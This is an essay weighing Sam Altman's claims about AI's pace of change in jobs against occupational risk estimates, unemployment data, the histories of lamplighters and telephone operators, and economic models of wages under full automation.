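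Richmond's framework assesses 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, on whether AI can do much of the work, whether a person must remain involved, and whether lower prices would bring in enough new demand. It puts 18 per cent of jobs at relatively high risk of automation in the short term. Another 24 per cent would be reorganised around the tasks that still need people, possibly with fewer workers, and 12 per cent could grow. The remaining 46 per cent, including electricians and roofers, should see less immediate change. Richmond stresses that these shares are not forecasts of job losses.

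OpenAI has an obvious interest in finding that fewer than one job in five is at high risk, and it used one of its own models to estimate both the need for people and how demand would respond. Some of the classifications also seem inconsistent. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations where demand responds most to lower prices, which would suggest growth. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the framework, instead gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganise, a category for work where demand does not grow enough. Nor does the framework support Altman's claim especially well. The jobs at risk, the jobs that reorganise and the jobs that grow add up to 54 per cent, so by OpenAI's own count most jobs face some near-term change.

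Richmond also compared unemployment across the groups. Between early 2024 and early 2026, it rose by 0.3 percentage points in the high-risk group and by 0.6 points among the jobs with less immediate change, the opposite of what mass automation would produce. But Richmond classified unemployed people by their last occupation, so none of the groups include graduates who never got a first job, the people for whom the payroll data look worst.

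### How a lag could end

Slow change so far does not guarantee slow change later, because some of the obstacles could disappear suddenly. Richmond concedes that adoption may jump at certain thresholds rather than rise smoothly, and that automation could eventually become so cheap that extra demand no longer protects employment. In call centres, for example, the forum post estimates that a person costs $2 to $10 per call and that an AI agent will cost pennies. If the AI fails on, say, one call in five, the company still has to keep staff, supervisors and a way of handing calls over. Once the AI handles nearly all calls, the company can cut most of that cost within a few contract renewals.

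The same warning applies to software. In the production formula, 180 per cent more coding yields 24 per cent more output if human work stays fixed. If AI also increased testing, reviewing and deciding by 180 per cent, output would rise by 180 per cent, and the people who had been the bottleneck would no longer be needed for those tasks. At He and colleagues' company, review had already begun to move to machines. Accountability rules and customers' preference for people would last longer, since better software does not remove them by itself.

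Altman's claim about pace has held up best so far on headcount. Most jobs still exist, and neither American payrolls nor Danish records show economy-wide losses from AI. Even young workers in exposed occupations, a rough stand-in for Amodei's entry-level white-collar jobs, would have to lose ground more than three times as fast as they have since 2022 for half their jobs to be gone by mid-2030. The claim holds up less well on hiring, where those same workers have fallen steadily further behind, though it is uncertain how much of that AI has caused. The most natural reading of Altman's sentence is that "change" means change in the content of the work. On that reading, programmers are a clear exception, and there is too little evidence on most other occupations to say whether they have changed more slowly than people expected.

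## Whether people would still have things to do beside superintelligence

All of that evidence comes from AI that still leaves people plenty of work. Altman's claim that people will not run out of things to do is harder to defend, because it also has to hold for the AI he forecasts, which is better than people at almost everything. He argues that work, or something like it, will remain because human wants have no fixed limit, past technologies created new work as they destroyed old work, and people want to be useful to each other.

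The evidence on whether people keep wanting more mostly supports Altman. In the 1930s John Maynard Keynes predicted that his generation's grandchildren would work 15 hours a week. He was quite wrong, as the economist Tyler Cowen said in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind. Even Germans work 30 to 32 hours, and people have taken much of their extra leisure as a longer retirement. But people can want a thing without wanting a person to provide it. A patient who wants a faster diagnosis may not care whether a doctor or a machine makes it. And wanting to be useful doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for your work. Altman's case therefore depends mostly on the history of new work.

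### New work since 1940

In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues estimated that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that had appeared since 1940. They compared successive editions of an index that census staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. The index gained "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

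The figure is approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If an occupation has 50 titles and 30 are new, the method counts 60 per cent of its workers as doing new work. In 1940 records, the number of people in new titles rose less than one for one with the share of titles that were new, so the method may overstate the total. Many of the new titles describe a speciality within an old trade, such as an electrician who installs solar panels. People were counselling the mentally ill before 1970, but there were too few of them for the index to list separately.

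Still, a great deal of work is new. To find out where it came from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automation if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. For example, a method for strengthening fingernails adds to what a nail technician can sell, while an automatic mail processor does a mail handler's job. New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation. Automation did not lead to new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected.

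New work came from inventions that gave people more to do and from rising demand, including demand for personal services as the population changed. This history doesn't show that destroying jobs creates new ones. A superintelligence that can perform nearly every task is at least a form of automation. Richer customers might still want more drama therapists, which would support Altman's claim if they wanted human ones. Before 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, for people without degrees, in low-paid services.

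### Lamplighters and telephone operators

Altman's example of a lost job is the lamplighter. New York installed its first electric street lamps in 1880, according to Sunday Magazine's *The Descent of Lamp-Lighting* (2024), which quotes a 1924 newspaper profile of the trade. Lighting a gas lamp took a deft twist of a stick, and a man who had mastered it could support a large family. Electric lighting reduced the job to pressing a button, which his son could do without missing school.

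Lamplighters resisted the loss of their trade. Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who studies the history of automation, writes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* that New York's lamplighters went on strike in April 1907 and left Manhattan's 25,000 gaslights dark. In the Belgian town of Verviers, lamplighters smashed the electric lamps. *Lamplighters Gone*, a 1929 article in the Auckland newspaper The Sun, reported that New York's last two gas lamplighters had just handed in their tools and started looking for other jobs. The trade had once employed more than 500 men in the city and had its own union.

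This history supports Altman on pace, since nearly half a century passed between the first electric street lamp and the last gas lamplighter. It fits less well with the idea that new work replaces old. In 1929, some of New York's electric lamps were not yet centrally controlled, so young men walked round switching them on and off. Electric lighting had created this job, but the same article predicted that central switching would eliminate it fairly soon.

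Census records make it possible to follow telephone operators, so their case shows more clearly whether displaced workers shared in the prosperity that Altman says would have amazed them. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities before and after the change with cities that still had operators. The number of young women working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 per cent, but young women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have a job as those before them. They became secretaries, typists and waitresses, often in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, and the paper found no sign of a large fall in wages.

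The women who already worked as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross matched them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods and looked them up again ten years later. Operators over 25 in the cities that had switched were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than their counterparts elsewhere. Operators who still had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. In a government survey at the time, 51 of 78 displaced operators had work a year later, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less.

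Altman's comparison therefore fits the lamplighter's grandchildren much better than it fits the lamplighter. Even the grandchildren could wait a long time to benefit. Frey notes that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1770 and 1840, while wages for poorer workers stagnated or fell.

Christopher Howse objected to the comparison for another reason in The Spectator's *An ode to lamplighting* (2024). Altman had said that nobody wishes they were a lamplighter, and Howse replied that he wasn't so sure, because he used to know one. The lamplighter, Stephen Fothergill, cycled round Paddington with a ladder in the 1950s, mending street lamps for the council while he learned the trumpet. He lived in a room with no bathroom, and his wife died of heroin addiction at 58, but Howse admires his interest in conversation, art and music. This gives Altman some support, since the best things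 Fothergill had to do were not his job, although his council wages paid for his room.

### When a machine can do the new work too

A displaced telephone operator could become a typist because the mechanical switch couldn't type. Superintelligence would leave displaced workers no such alternative. The blog Jabberwocking argues that it's "game over" if AI can do anything, because AI could then also do any new job better and more cheaply.

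The standard reply is comparative advantage, the principle that a worker who is worse at everything can still be worth employing because the better producer's time is limited. Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay that he reissued in 2026. In an hour, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as an engineer and the human as a doctor yields $2,200. Using the AI as the doctor yields $1,000 plus whatever the human can produce elsewhere, which is less than $200, so the human keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much as the AI would in it.

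How much the human earns depends on the price of machine time. Suppose an AI needs $a$ hours of machine time to do what a person does in one hour, and a machine-hour rents for $p$ dollars. No employer who can rent the machine will pay the person more than

$$w = a \times p$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.02, so the machine does an hour of human work in 72 seconds. If the machine rents for $2,000 an hour because it has other valuable uses, a person can earn up to $40 an hour. If the rent falls to $20, the person can earn at most $0.40 an hour, or $16 for a 40-hour week, which is too little to live on even though the person still has a comparative advantage.

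*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Another forum post, *on comparative advantage and agi*, adds that the market wage for much human labour could fall below subsistence. It points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

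Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that people would still have work because computing power will always be scarce relative to its uses. More AI makes society richer, richer people want more, and the extra demand keeps machine time expensive. Chips are also hard to make, and the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. He is more worried about energy and land, which people also need. People gave up horses because city land and human effort had more profitable uses, and AI owners could likewise bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford it.

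When Smith reissued the essay, he suggested laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. This is in tension with "The Intelligence Age", which calls for as many chips and as much power as possible to make AI abundant. Smith would reply that abundance alone does no harm, because demand grows with it. That may be right, but it is a prediction about prices that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee.

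Machine time may not stay scarce relative to people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs $10^{11}$ to $10^{13}$ operations a second for reasoning, and that the world's AI capacity in 2025 was about $10^{22}$ operations a second. By those estimates, at least a billion copies could run at once. A superintelligence would presumably need far more computing power per copy, but capacity is also growing.

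### What models of full automation predict for wages

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, wages settle at the value of the computing resources needed to replace the worker, which is the rule in the example above. Total output becomes a simple sum of what machines and people contribute. With only one kind of work, it would be

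$$Y = p\,(C + aL)$$

where $C$ is machine-hours and $L$ is hours of human work. Take 100 human hours at the $40 wage, which produce $4,000. Beside two machine-hours at $2,000 each, people earn half of all income. Beside 198 machine-hours, they earn the same $4,000 out of $400,000, or 1 per cent. Nobody's pay has fallen, but nearly all the growth has gone to the owners of the machines. In Restrepo's model labour's share of income eventually approaches zero.

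Wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that labour's falling share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output by enough to compensate. They argue that the share is still too high to maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrial countries. But in their model, once the share drops below a certain point, further falls reduce wages. If the share approached zero, it would be well below that point unless capital grew enough to move the point.

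Restrepo assumes that every kind of work takes about the same computing power to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* drops that assumption because physical skills that people find easy may take machines far more computing power than reasoning does. People could then keep essential physical work, and a share of income, for a long time. They would keep that work indefinitely only if computing power stopped growing or machines could never do it. In the meantime, plumbers would fare better than the office workers whom AI has affected first.

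"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI", by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models a more abrupt ending. As Smith summarises it, people move into a shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do, and their work remains valuable because the machines' output depends on it. When machines take over the last of those tasks, people go from being a necessary complement to machines to being a poor substitute for them, and wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero. If machines can never do a few of the tasks, wages can instead rise without limit. So even after a long period of slow change and good pay, workers would have little basis for predicting which ending to expect.

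### Work where the human is the product

The economist Alex Imas thinks people will keep doing some tasks because customers want a person to do them. In a passage Smith quotes, Imas predicts that the durable jobs will be in a "relational sector", where "the human element is the product itself". His examples include nurses, therapists, teachers, personal chefs and live performers. He expects monitoring AI systems to be only a transitional job.

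People's preference for human workers is a better answer to superintelligence than comparative advantage, because it avoids the wage ceiling. If an audience wants a human singer, machines can't supply one, so her pay depends on what the audience will spend. This preference also matches Altman's May 2026 explanation that people care about dealing with people.

Smith is "a bit skeptical" because he has seen people pay extra for a driverless Waymo car to avoid dealing with a human Uber driver, and he suspects that children who grow up with AI tutors and chatbot companions will want human contact less. The taxi example is weaker than it looks, since passengers are buying a journey rather than the driver's company, but it shows that human contact can lower what people will pay for a service as well as raise it. Many jobs are more like driving than singing. Someone with an insurance claim, for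 example, mostly wants the money, and will take a machine that pays promptly over a sympathetic clerk who is slower.

Customers also need money to pay for human company. If labour's share of income becomes very small, most spending on singers and personal chefs will have to come from people who own capital or receive payments from the state. Cowen expects work by human artists and thinkers to keep a special meaning, but he also expects fewer people to do it, each of them more important, which would favour stars such as Taylor Swift over the average musician.

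### Having things to do, a job and an income

People could easily have "things to do", in Altman's phrase, without having the jobs or incomes they hope for. A pensioner may have a full week and a good income without a job. The person earning at most $0.40 an hour has a job but can't live on the pay. An operator who lost her job in 1930 and kept house afterwards had plenty to do but depended on someone else's wage.

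Superintelligence is unlikely to leave people with nothing to do. People still play chess even though computers beat them, and Cowen expects "a surfeit of meaning" for quite a long time, as societies rebuild their institutions around AI. He also expects paid work, including collecting data for AI systems and taking part in medical experiments, and doesn't foresee mass unemployment. Such jobs might not look "real" today. They also might not pay enough, and people who could no longer live on their labour would need help through taxes, benefits or a share in the ownership of AI. Altman proposed something like this in 2021, but his passage on jobs doesn't mention it.

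### Whether the essay is consistent

There are three ways that jobs could change slowly even if superintelligence arrives by the early 2030s, but each requires Altman to concede something.

The technology could arrive long before most employers reorganise around it. Cowen points out that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He doesn't think AI will take that long, but he thinks an estimate of a year or two is very wrong, because people are slow. But the same delay would postpone the prosperity Altman promises, since an economy can't get rich from a superintelligence that few firms use. A system better than people at almost everything should also be better at redesigning a claims office or testing new software, two of the tasks that slow adoption today. Legal rules and people's unwillingness to change would still slow adoption.

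Altman's claim about pace could cover only the years before superintelligence. This reading fits his wording best, because he makes the claim while discussing labour markets "in the coming years". It also makes the claim far less reassuring, since it would stop applying within roughly a decade of the essay. After that, only his vaguer promise that people will have things to do would remain. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can fall suddenly after calm years.

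The remaining possibility is that people will keep preferring human workers, even when a machine is better. That could keep nurses and performers employed indefinitely. But to protect most jobs, the preference would have to extend to work that customers never see, such as bookkeeping and warehouse work, and there is little sign that it does.
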